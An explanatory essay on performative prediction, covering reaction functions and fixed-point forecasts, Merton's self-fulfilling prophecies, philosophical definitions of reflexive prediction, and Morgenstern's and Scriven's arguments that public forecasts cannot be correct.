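# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, and the fixed-point proofs that a public forecast can be correct

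## How publishing a forecast can change what it predicts

Publishing a forecast can change its outcome, because people who learn of it may act differently. Suppose an economist sees in early spring that wheat growers are about to sow far more than buyers will want, and predicts a glut and a low price at harvest. Growers read the prediction in the newspapers, plant some of their fields with barley instead, and harvest less wheat, so the price ends up well above the predicted one. The economist was right about the market as it stood in spring, and the prediction would have come true if it had not been published.

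Publishing a forecast about human affairs commonly changes the outcome, either toward the forecast or away from it. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not influence its orbit, as the sociologist Merton remarked in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The computer scientists Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two everyday examples of the effect in *Performative Prediction*. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued about such cases for about a century, and since 2020 machine learning researchers have used the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes what it predicts. Much of the argument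 has been about whether a forecaster can publish a forecast about people, let them react to it, and still be right.

### The wheat forecast in numbers

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which the people they concern never learn of, from public forecasts, which those people learn of and may react to.

Suppose wheat growers expect last year's price of $8 a bushel. Without a published forecast, they will sow enough wheat to push the harvest price down to $5, so $5 is the correct private forecast. Suppose also that growers fully believe whatever price the economist publishes, and that each extra dollar in the published price leads them to sow enough extra wheat to lower the harvest price by 50 cents. If the economist publishes $5, growers expect $3 less than they otherwise would and sow less wheat, so the harvest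 price is $1.50 higher than it would have been, at $6.50.

Publishing $6.50 instead would overcorrect. Growers who read "$6.50" sow more wheat than growers who read "$5", and the price then comes out at $5.75. The only forecast that works is $6, because growers who read "$6" sow exactly the quantity of wheat that sells for $6.

The general tool behind this arithmetic is the reaction function, written R(P), which gives the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes the forecast P. For the wheat market it is

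R(P) = 9 − 0.5P

so that R(5) = 6.50, R(6.50) = 5.75 and R(6) = 6. A forecast for which R(P) = P is a fixed point: the outcome matches it after everyone has reacted. A public forecast that is a fixed point is a correct public forecast.

On a graph, the curve R(P) shows the outcome for each published forecast P, with forecasts on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical axis. Outcome and forecast are equal along the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the published forecast turns out too low, and where it is below, too high. A fixed point is where the curve meets the diagonal. The wheat curve is a straight line that slopes downwards and crosses the diagonal once, at $6.

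The curve depends on how much growers trust the forecaster as well as on how they farm. Suppose growers only half trust the economist and expect a price midway between the published one and their old $8. The reaction function becomes R(P) = 7 − 0.25P, and the correct public forecast drops from $6 to $5.60. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes the general point that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, each way suppliers form their expectations has its own correct public forecast. A forecaster who gains or loses credibility therefore has to publish a different number, even if nothing about wheat has changed.

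### Flat, rising and falling reactions

What happens to a forecaster who simply publishes the private forecast, unchanged, depends on the shape of the curve.

If nobody reacts to the forecast, the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so the curve is flat. It crosses the diagonal only once, at the private forecast, and publishing that forecast doesn't make it less accurate. This is true of the comet forecast, and also of an economic forecast that nobody reads.

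Elections are the standard example of a rising curve. Suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote if no forecast were published, in a race that voters had assumed was even. Suppose also that some voters like to back a winner, so each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50 adds a fifth of a point to the candidate's vote. This is a bandwagon effect. If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 56 per cent, the candidate will get 57.2 per cent. The correct public forecast is 57.5 per cent.

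Now suppose there is an underdog effect: some voters rally to whoever is behind, and each point above 50 in the published forecast lowers the candidate's vote share by a fifth of a point. The curve then slopes downward. If the pollster publishes 56, the candidate gets 54.8. The correct public forecast is 55.

So the pollster who ignores the reaction comes out too low in the first election and too high in the second. (The wheat economist, who also faced a falling curve, came out too low, because that forecast was below what people had expected rather than above it.) One line of algebra covers all these cases. Write E for what people expected before publication and F for the private forecast. Since F is what happens when people act on their old expectation, F = R(E). If people fully believe the forecast and the curve is a straight line with slope b, then the error from publishing F unchanged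 is

R(F) − F = R(F) − R(E) = b(F − E)

The error is the strength of the reaction multiplied by the size of the surprise, meaning the gap between the forecast and what people already believed. For wheat that is −0.5 × (5 − 8), or $1.50, and for the bandwagon election it is 0.2 × (56 − 50), or 1.2 points. Publishing a forecast that matches what people already believed doesn't change the outcome, however strongly they react to surprises. The error arises when a forecast tells people something new, which is the kind of forecast they want.

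Whether a curve rises or falls depends on the people involved. Palacio-Vera divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two routes are hermits, since each wants the emptier road. Depositors who have heard a rumour about their bank are trackers, since each wants to withdraw their money if the others are going to. In Palacio-Vera's model, the line relating people's expectations to their behaviour has a slope of −1 if everybody is a hermit, +1 if everybody is a tracker, and between the two for a mixed population.

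Rising curves also occur outside crowds of voters and depositors. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target around which the semiconductor industry planned its research and investment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore, who called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every firm knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace.

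Real reactions to a forecast can also change direction. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. It argues that a price is most likely to help bring about what it forecasts when there is no rival signal, such as a poll or an expert consensus. The price is most likely to work against itself when victory looks so certain that the favourite's supporters stay at home, or when its visibility mobilises the other side. A single race could pass through both conditions as the favourite's lead grows, so its reaction curve would rise over one stretch and fall over another.

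### Four questions

A public forecast raises four separate questions: does a correct one exist, is there only one, can the forecaster find it, and is it a good one to publish? In the wheat market, there was exactly one correct forecast, the economist needed only a little algebra to find it, and nothing seemed wrong with publishing it. In other cases, any of the four answers can be no while others are yes.

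There may be no correct forecast if all the growers switch crops at the same price. If the published price is below $6, they all plant barley, wheat runs short, and it sells for $8. If the published price is $6 or more, they all plant wheat, and it sells for $4. No published price can be correct in this case, because the curve jumps over the diagonal at $6 without touching it. The 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon exclude such cases by assuming that outcomes stay within bounds and that the curve has no jumps. These assumptions imply at least one crossing. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the continuity assumption misdescribes society and conclude that the result rarely applies.

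If the curve is continuous and falling, only one forecast can be correct, because the diagonal rises and the two can meet only once. A rising curve can meet the diagonal several times if it is somewhere steeper than the diagonal. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. The more confident the answer, the more money and effort the start-up attracts. Heitzig supposes that three answers would each be correct if announced: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, because announcing slightly less than 0.8 would make the chance of success fall below the announced figure, and announcing slightly more would make it rise above it. A forecaster who is free to pick among the three therefore helps decide how likely the start-up is to succeed,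 and the founder's question gives no grounds for that choice.

Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. To compute $6, the economist had to know the 50-cent reaction and how much the growers trusted the forecast. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation, including the one for how far suppliers will believe the announcement, and so may never learn what the correct public forecast is. Trial and error sometimes finds it. If the same conditions returned each spring and the economist always published the previous harvest's price, the forecasts would run $5, $6.50, $5.75, about $6.13, and so on, approaching $6. But if growers reacted twice as strongly, so that R(P) = 12 − P, the forecasts would alternate between $5 and $7 forever and never reach the correct forecast of $6.

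The 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist but did not show how to find them efficiently. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster who can publish forecasts, watch the outcomes and learn from them can always find a forecasting rule that matches outcomes on average, using a reasonable amount of data and computation. This holds even if the reaction to the forecast has jumps, provided that outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may choose the published number partly at random.

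A correct forecast may not deserve publication, which is easy to miss in the wheat example because $6 wheat sounds harmless. Merton's main example was a solvent bank that failed because its depositors believed a rumour that it would fail. A public forecast of the failure would have been correct in every sense defined so far, but the depositors would have been better off without it.

Accurate forecasts can be misleading even when they harm nobody. Perdomo constructs a case in which forecasts pass every test of calibration (agreement between forecasts and outcomes on average) but explain none of the variation in outcomes, although other forecasts would have made the outcomes easier to predict. More generally, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can predict well either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict. Forecasters can also have an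 incentive to publish something other than the fixed point. Economists and statisticians grade probability forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give honest forecasts the best expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when the forecast can affect the event, a forecaster may score better with some other number, even if there is exactly one correct public forecast.

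In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of the economy were impossible. Merton's essay on self-fulfilling prophecies followed in 1948. In 1954 Simon, writing on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing on prices, proved that a public forecast can be correct. A dispute over Simon's mathematics began in 1982. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction in 2020, and Perdomo's result on finding correct forecasts followed in March 2025. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviewed the field. In June 2026 Heitzig returned to the problem that more than one answer can be correct, this time for AI systems that only answer questions.

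## What makes a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true only because someone published it, and self-defeating if it turns out false only because someone published it. In the wheat market, the price would have been $5 without a published forecast. The forecast of $5 is self-defeating because publishing it leads to a price of $6.50. The forecast of $6 is self-fulfilling because wheat sells for $6 only if growers have read that it will. The forecast of Halley's comet is neither, because it is correct whether or not anyone publishes it.

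Sociologists and philosophers have defined the two terms in several other ways since the 1930s. These definitions differ in which cases they include and lead to different views of what a fulfilled forecast proves about the theory behind it.

### Merton's bank

Merton wrote about self-defeating forecasts before self-fulfilling ones. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), he observed that a public prediction becomes a new element in the situation and can change the course of events. His example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised and bargained collectively, and this slowed the trend. By 1948 Merton was calling such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy", but he left it to a footnote because his subject was now the self-fulfilling prophecy.

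Merton built the 1948 essay on a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton called this the Thomas theorem, though it is an observation and has no proof. People respond to what they believe a situation to be, so a mistaken belief can have real effects. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that this is a truism, and that a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires the effects to make the world match the belief. Someone who jumps out of a window because they wrongly think the house is on fire may break a leg, but their belief is still false.

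In Merton's story, it is 1932 and the Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it to withdraw their own savings. The longer queue alarms still more people, until the withdrawals make the bank insolvent.

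A self-fulfilling prophecy, Merton wrote, is "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The prophecy must be false at the start. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the depositors would only have discovered that the rumour was true. Because the bank was solvent, its closure is misleading, and whoever started the rumour can cite it as proof of having been right from the beginning. Merton called this a "reign of error".

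Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to take strikers' jobs. Merton argued that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers. This is stronger evidence than his bank example, which he made up.

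Biggs doubts another of Merton's examples, in which white Americans believed Black Americans to be less intelligent, spent little on their schools, and then cited their poor education as confirmation. The belief may have been an excuse for hatred and fear rather than the reason for the low spending. Biggs asks what would have happened if white people had changed their minds about intelligence and nothing else had changed. If they still wouldn't have paid for equal schools, the belief did not fulfil itself.

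Biggs also finds the requirement of initial falsehood too strict. Suppose police attack an unruly crowd because they believe it to be violent, and the crowd fights back. The crowd would have dispersed quietly if the police had held back, but it may make no sense to ask whether it was "really" peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore requires the initial belief to be "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have replaced it and led to a different result.

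For Biggs, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening, a condition that Merton left implicit. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, and this makes their shared expectation true. They know this, so Biggs does not count the expectation as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The $6 wheat forecast would not count either if the economist explained to growers that $6 is the right number only because they are going to read it. Merton's depositors do meet the condition, because they never realise that they caused the bank to fail.

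### Later definitions

Merton's depositors held a false belief about the present, namely that their bank was insolvent. A forecast that the bank will fail next week is harder to call false at the outset, since next week hasn't happened yet. The philosopher Roger Buck, in *Reflexive Predictions* (1963), could see no clear meaning in the idea that the same prediction of the same event is false at one time and true at another. He compared what happened with what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private. "Reflexive" was his word for self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions together. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out Buck's four conditions, which are roughly these:

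1. The forecast would have had the opposite truth value if its publication status had been different.
2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs that moved them if its publication status had been different.
3. They believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so if someone had published it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the forecaster, to whoever calls the forecast reflexive, or to that person's audience.

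The requirement of surprise excludes ordinary cases such as railway timetables. A railway's forecast that passengers will be waiting for the 8.05 comes true because the railway publishes the timetable, but nobody finds this remarkable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with Buck on other points, but in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) he agreed that social scientists tacitly distinguish normal from abnormal conditions when they call a prediction reflexive. The drawback of the requirement is that whether a forecast counts as reflexive then depends partly on what somebody expected.

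George Romanos (1973) dropped the requirement of surprise from the definition, along with any mention of people and their beliefs. He defined a prediction as reflexive if and only if the way the forecaster words and spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Vetterling (1976), in *More on Reflexive Predictions*, accepted most of this but dropped the wording, so that only the spreading of the prediction counted. Both definitions leave open whether reflexive predictions occur outside human affairs, whereas Buck's ruled them out by mentioning "social actors".

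Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, read Romanos's version as requiring that publication be enough to bring about the predicted event, and found two faults in it. One is that a forecast can meet this requirement even if the event would have happened anyway. If a bank is about to fail because of bad loans, a published forecast of its failure is not self-fulfilling in the usual sense, even if the forecast would have been enough to cause the failure by itself.

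The other fault in Romanos's definition is that it excludes forecasts that make an event much more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters plan to decide by tossing coins. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall for Jones, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not intended to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith can win only if all ten coins fall for Smith. The announcement has turned a near-certain defeat into a near-certain victory, but the forecast isn't self-fulfilling on Romanos's definition because Jones could still lose. To fix this, Kopec called a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event, and strongly reflexive if publishing it reverses whether the event happens. Since chance plays some part in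 most social events, he thought few social predictions would be strongly reflexive.

Kopec's probabilities still leave out some cases. In the bandwagon election of the previous section, the candidate would get 56 per cent without a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60, the candidate gets 58. Publishing the forecast moves the result halfway towards it, but in that simple model the forecast has zero probability of being true whether or not it is published.

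Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, makes this objection with a real experiment. In 1981 the psychologists Marwell and Ames gave people resources that they could keep or contribute to a public good. A strong version of economic theory predicts that nobody will contribute anything. Most groups contributed between 40 and 60 per cent on average, but economics graduate students contributed only about 20 per cent. If the students had learned selfishness from the theory, then the theory had made their behaviour more like its prediction, although the prediction of zero was still wrong. Many social scientists regard this as a model case of a self-fulfilling theory, yet Kopec's definition treats it as an extremely weak one. (It may not be a case at all: some later studies suggest that selfish people are more likely to choose economics in the first place.)

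Harel defines self-fulfillment and self-defeat as relations between a theory, the predictions that follow from it, and a set of agents who react, rather than as properties of a single prediction. For example, a theory of wheat prices is self-defeating if its earlier predictions were true, a later one was false, growers believed the later one, this belief explains why they planted less, and their planting less was enough to make that prediction false. The definition of a self-fulfilling theory is the same, with "true" and "false" swapped.

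Comparing earlier and later predictions is practical because nobody can observe what the price would have been if the economist had kept quiet, but anyone with the data can check whether the theory worked before growers believed it and failed afterwards. However, a good record in earlier years does not show what caused this year's failure. Suppose the growers planted less, and a hailstorm then destroyed so much wheat that the price would have risen even if they had planted as usual. All of Harel's conditions hold, but the forecast would have been false anyway. Kopec raised the same difficulty against Romanos.

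Experiments can sometimes answer counterfactual questions. Biggs describes one by Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), who told teachers that some of their pupils, in fact picked at random, had unusually high potential. The other pupils in the class show roughly what would have happened without the prediction. Such an experiment can show whether predictions of this kind are self-fulfilling on average, but not whether a particular prediction was.

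### Hard cases

Suppose a scientist forecasts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear over some period, and the forecast would otherwise be slightly too high. Newspaper editors report the forecast because they think it will interest readers, perhaps because the scientist is famous, but they form no opinion about whether it is correct. Their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. On Romanos's and Vetterling's definitions the forecast is self-fulfilling, because spreading it made it true. Harel, who invented the case, thinks it should not count, since nobody acted on a belief in what the forecast said. In a simpler variant, a scholar forecasts the number of papers that will appear in a group of open journals. The forecast would be one too high, but the scholar publishes it in one of those journals, where it counts as the additional paper.

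The better answer depends on the purpose of the question. Harel wants to know how belief in a theory affects its success, and the editors have no such belief. A forecaster who wants to publish the right number has to allow for the extra newspaper reports, just as the economist has to allow for growers who plant barley. The reaction function R(P) includes every effect of publishing P.

Conversely, a forecast that everybody has read and nobody believes will usually have no effect, and neither Buck nor Harel would call it reflexive. But growers may change their minds years later, after watching the theory succeed, and start to act on forecasts that were public all along. Harel argues from this that belief is what matters, not publication. A better argument for this is that a forecast can have effects without anyone publishing it. If a scientist publishes only a theory, people who believe it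 can work out the forecast for themselves.

People can also react to a forecast because they disbelieve it. Suppose a finance minister announces that a bank will survive the month, and depositors who distrust the minister take the announcement as a sign of trouble. They withdraw their money and the bank fails, although nobody believed the forecast. Harel's definition excludes this case because it requires the agents to believe the forecast. But the forecast is self-defeating by the definition at the start of this section, because publication made it false when it would otherwise have been true.

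Suppose a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents something that can, so the asteroid misses. Harel uses this case to show that self-defeating forecasts can also occur outside the social sciences. The theory behind the forecast is pure physics, but the forecast can still defeat itself if someone is able to act on it.

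Harel offers the snow leopard as a real example. Some decades ago, many scientists expected it to become extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. This example is plausible but less clear than the asteroid, because the record would look much the same if the original forecasts had failed only because they were too pessimistic.

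In each of these cases people react to the forecast, but Grünbaum had argued in 1956 that the reaction need not come from people. He imagined a computer that predicts that a missile will miss its target on its present course. The computer sends the missile new instructions based on this prediction, and the missile changes course and hits the target. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from wheat growers changing their planting after they read a forecast of a glut.

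Buck replied that the growers act on a belief, while the missile only executes commands. Grünbaum answered that he had aimed his example at Merton's claim that such predictions never occur in nature, not at Buck's definition. Buck concluded that the two of them were "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other", and Harel agrees. The missile case counts as self-defeating if the definition requires only that sending the prediction makes it false, but not if the definition requires social actors.

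Harel holds that only agents, meaning beings that act on their beliefs to reach their goals, can react in the relevant sense. Harel considers humans the only such agents known today, but animals, aliens, robots or advanced AI systems could in principle be agents too. The forecaster's calculation is the same whether or not the thing reacting is an agent. If a trading program sells shares whenever a forecast of a fall in their price is published, the price drops whether or not the program has beliefs.

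### The Oedipus effect, looping effects and performativity

Three better-known terms overlap with these definitions. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper called "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event" the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. Popper's definition is much wider than Merton's idea, although Biggs treats the two as the same. It includes influence that helps to cause or prevent the event, and influence too slight to make a true prediction false. Popper also extended it to the effect of any information on the situation it refers to.

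The philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effects" start from a classification rather than a forecast, and no single prediction comes true or false. When psychologists or social workers classify people, those people may embrace or resist the label, and so change what people with that label are like. Experts then have to revise their account of the group, which can set off further changes. Hacking thought looping effects varied too much for a general account of them to be possible, so Lowe regards work on self-fulfilling science as an attempt to give a general account of one particular kind.

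In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie uses "performativity" to discuss economic models as tools. His main example is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing stock options. Traders in Chicago carried sheets of prices calculated from it, and market prices moved closer to the formula's. MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, and uses "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a model makes the market less like it. A trader could use the sheets for convenience without believing that the formula was true, so performativity doesn't require the belief that Harel insists on.

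### What a fulfilled forecast proves about a theory

Scientists often test a theory by checking whether its predictions come true. Merton's "reign of error" is a warning about this test, and Kopec works out how badly it can mislead. He imagines an economist whose worthless theory implies that a sound bank will collapse. The economist publishes this prediction, the customers panic, and the bank collapses. Does the collapse support the theory?

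One standard way to answer is to compare how probable the collapse was if the theory is true with how probable it was if the theory is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The collapse is evidence for the theory if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is 1. When the published prediction is strongly self-fulfilling, the bank is certain to collapse after publication whether the theory is true or false. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the economist learns nothing about the theory from the collapse.

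For weakly self-fulfilling predictions, the result can go in any direction. Kopec shows this with an election in which three people, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps the prediction private, each person votes by tossing a fair coin. X then wins with probability 3/4 if A votes for X and 1/4 if A votes for Y, a likelihood ratio of 3. The table compares this with three ways the voters might react to an announcement. In the last two rows, A votes first and tells the others.

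| Effect of announcing that X will win | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A voted for X, given that X won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X; A and C toss coins | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| B and C vote for X if A votes for Y; otherwise they toss coins | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| B and C vote for X if A votes for X; otherwise they toss coins | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

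All three announcements are weakly self-fulfilling, because they raise X's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, 7/8 and 5/8 respectively. But if the announcement wins over B, X's victory is weaker evidence for the hypothesis that led the analyst to predict it than it would be without an announcement. If B and C copy A, it is stronger evidence. If B and C rally to X only when A has deserted, X's victory is evidence against the hypothesis.

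Kopec admits that these elections are highly unrealistic, but banks could behave in similar ways. If depositors inspect a bank's accounts before they panic, a run after a published warning is good evidence that the bank was weak. If instead the central bank rescues weak banks but not sound ones, a collapse after the warning would suggest that the bank had been sound.

A self-defeating forecast can make a correct theory look false. The published $5 wheat forecast failed only because growers reacted to it, so its failure isn't evidence against the economist's theory. Buck thought social scientists could cope with such false refutations and with false confirmations, and Grünbaum found his advice helpful. Kopec considers that view premature, because to correct for the reaction to a forecast, a scientist has to know both that people reacted and how they would have reacted if the theory had been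 false.

A scientist who only wants to test a theory can keep a forecast from affecting the outcome by sealing it in an envelope until the event is over, but a forecaster whose job is to inform the public has to publish the forecast beforehand.

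## The argument that correct public economic forecasts are impossible

Oskar Morgenstern wrote much of his case against economic forecasting at Harvard, whose forecasting service tried to predict booms and slumps. The service followed three curves, for speculation, business activity and the money market, and expected them to turn one after another. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), Morgenstern (1928) objected that an economy is too complex to follow such regular patterns. He added that any widely accepted forecast will set off reactions that make it fail. A reviewer wrote in *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting* (1929) that the book might give the field a new direction if it got the attention it deserved.

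### The regress of corrections

Morgenstern's argument about reactions can be set out in six premises:

1. Businesses and households plan according to what they expect, so a change in their expectations changes what they do.
2. A trusted forecast changes their expectations. Once it is public, it is one more fact (a "datum") for them to take into account.
3. They act on it, and the outcome then differs from the forecast.
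4. To be right, the forecaster must therefore predict the reaction too, and publish a forecast corrected for it.
5. People take the corrected forecast into account as well, and their new reaction makes it wrong in turn.
6. The same happens to every later correction, so the corrections never end.

Morgenstern concluded that no forecast of the economy can be both public and correct.

He had other reasons for pessimism, which *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) sorts into arguments about economic data, economic processes and economic actors. On data, he argued that economic samples are too small and too mixed for statistical induction. A country has a business cycle every few years, and by the next one its industries, banks and laws have changed, so a statistician can't treat the cycles as repeated trials of the same experiment.

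That argument is about missing knowledge. It counts equally against a secret forecast, as does the complaint that economies are too complex. Premise 4 also raises a problem of knowledge, since the forecaster may not know how people will react. But premises 5 and 6 are meant to hold even for a forecaster who knows everything about the economy, including how everyone in it would react to any announcement. Only this part of the argument is meant to show that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, and it applies only to public forecasts.

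The two parts of the argument are in tension. If nobody can forecast the economy, there is no correct private forecast for publication to make wrong. Morgenstern could reply that even if forecasters solved the problem of knowledge, they would still face the regress.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the regress with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story, and used the example again in a 1935 paper on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium. Economists often assumed that everyone in a market foresees the future correctly. Morgenstern pointed out that each person's future depends on what other people will do, and that they are also trying to foresee what everyone else will do.

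In the story, Holmes leaves London on the train to Dover to escape to the Continent. Moriarty, who wants to kill him, hires a faster train. Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty's train rushes past. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury, a cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on the train to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision by one of the two, not further reasoning, could end this chain. He concluded that perfect foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

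Suppose a newspaper forecasts where Holmes will get off the train, and he and Moriarty both read it on the platform. If it names Canterbury, Moriarty will go there to kill him, so Holmes will stay on to Dover. If it names Dover, Moriarty will go to Dover, so Holmes will get off at Canterbury. Neither forecast can be correct.

Nobody in the wheat market has a comparable reason to want the forecast to fail. Growers who plant for a forecast price of $6 are glad if wheat sells for $6 at harvest. If the forecast is $5, they plant less because wheat is less profitable at that price, not to prove the economist wrong. Perfect foresight is also compatible with equilibrium here, since growers who all expect $6 have all foreseen the price correctly.

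Even the chase has a solution of a kind. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann worked it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They supposed that catching Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty, that losing him to the Continent is worth −50, and that missing him while he is stuck at Canterbury is worth 0. Holmes wants Moriarty's result to be as low as possible. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*, his average result is

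- 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) if Holmes goes to Dover
- 100(1 − *p*) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury

The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, and Holmes then can't gain by choosing one station over the other. The same reasoning gives Holmes a 60 per cent chance of getting off at Canterbury. With these odds, the two men end up at the same station 48 per cent of the time.

A newspaper could print those odds without giving either man a reason to deviate from them. So in this case a forecast can remain correct after publication if it gives probabilities, but not if it names a station.

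### Scriven's contrary agent

Holmes wants the forecast to fail because he wants to stay alive. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered someone who simply wants to prove the forecaster wrong. He called a person "contrapredictive" if they gain more from doing something unpredicted than they could lose by taking the worst option instead of the best.

Scriven's proof needs three conditions. The chooser must be rational and have at least two options, must be contrapredictive towards this predictor, and must know what information the predictor has, with enough time and computing power to work out what it implies. Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will take a certain option. The chooser can work this out and will therefore take a different one. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concluded that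 the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none at all.

Unlike Morgenstern's forecaster, who could be right in private, Scriven's predictor keeps the prediction secret and still can't be right, because the chooser can reconstruct it.

Scriven argued that a chooser could defy even a predictor who knew everything about him, and he offered an experiment that anyone can try. Someone guesses aloud whether the chooser will turn his head left or right, and the chooser turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching that predictor's. After ten rounds, the chooser has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the all-knowing predictor's is less than one in a thousand.

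Scriven thought that predicting percentages wouldn't help. If the predictor says that the chooser will choose from the first half of the options *r* per cent of the time, the chooser can do so 100 − *r* per cent of the time. But if the predictor says 50 per cent, a chooser who follows this rule will do so 50 per cent of the time, and the prediction will be correct. To make it wrong, the chooser has to break the rule at 50 and jump to some other figure.

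His result covers fewer cases than his paper's title suggests. He accepted that people who don't mind being predicted can often be predicted, even when they know the prediction. He also thought his theorem did not affect Herbert Simon's 1954 proof about election forecasts, because Simon's pollster knows two things the voters don't: how they would vote without a forecast, and how they would react to one. A hostile voter rich enough to find out both could still make the forecast wrong, so hostile readers remain a possible exception to the proofs.

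### Embedded prediction

It is also easy to build a machine that acts against any prediction it is shown. Ismael (2019) considers such a device in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. The French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe, and could therefore predict everything that would happen in it. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to tell the device what the device was going to do.

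Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, answer that it depends on whether the predictor is part of the world it is predicting. If it is, they call the prediction "embedded". An embedded prediction is a physical event with its own effects, which are usually too small to matter. For example, an astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but not enough to make a forecast of Jupiter's orbit wrong. An "external" predictor would be outside the universe and have no effect on it.

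In their example, a predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. The device reads the slip and then outputs the other number. If *P* is the number on the slip, the prediction is correct only if

*P* = not-*P*

which has no solution. More knowledge doesn't help. Suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then everybody, including the predictor, knows that the slip will say 0 and the device will output 1. But the predictor can't write 1, because the device would then output 0.

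An external predictor does not have this difficulty. The laws of the universe fix both the number on the slip and the device's output, so an external predictor can work out both and predict the output correctly. An embedded predictor's prediction is itself the number on the slip. The laws already supply two equations for the two unknowns, and requiring the number to equal the output adds a third. The three equations may have no joint solution.

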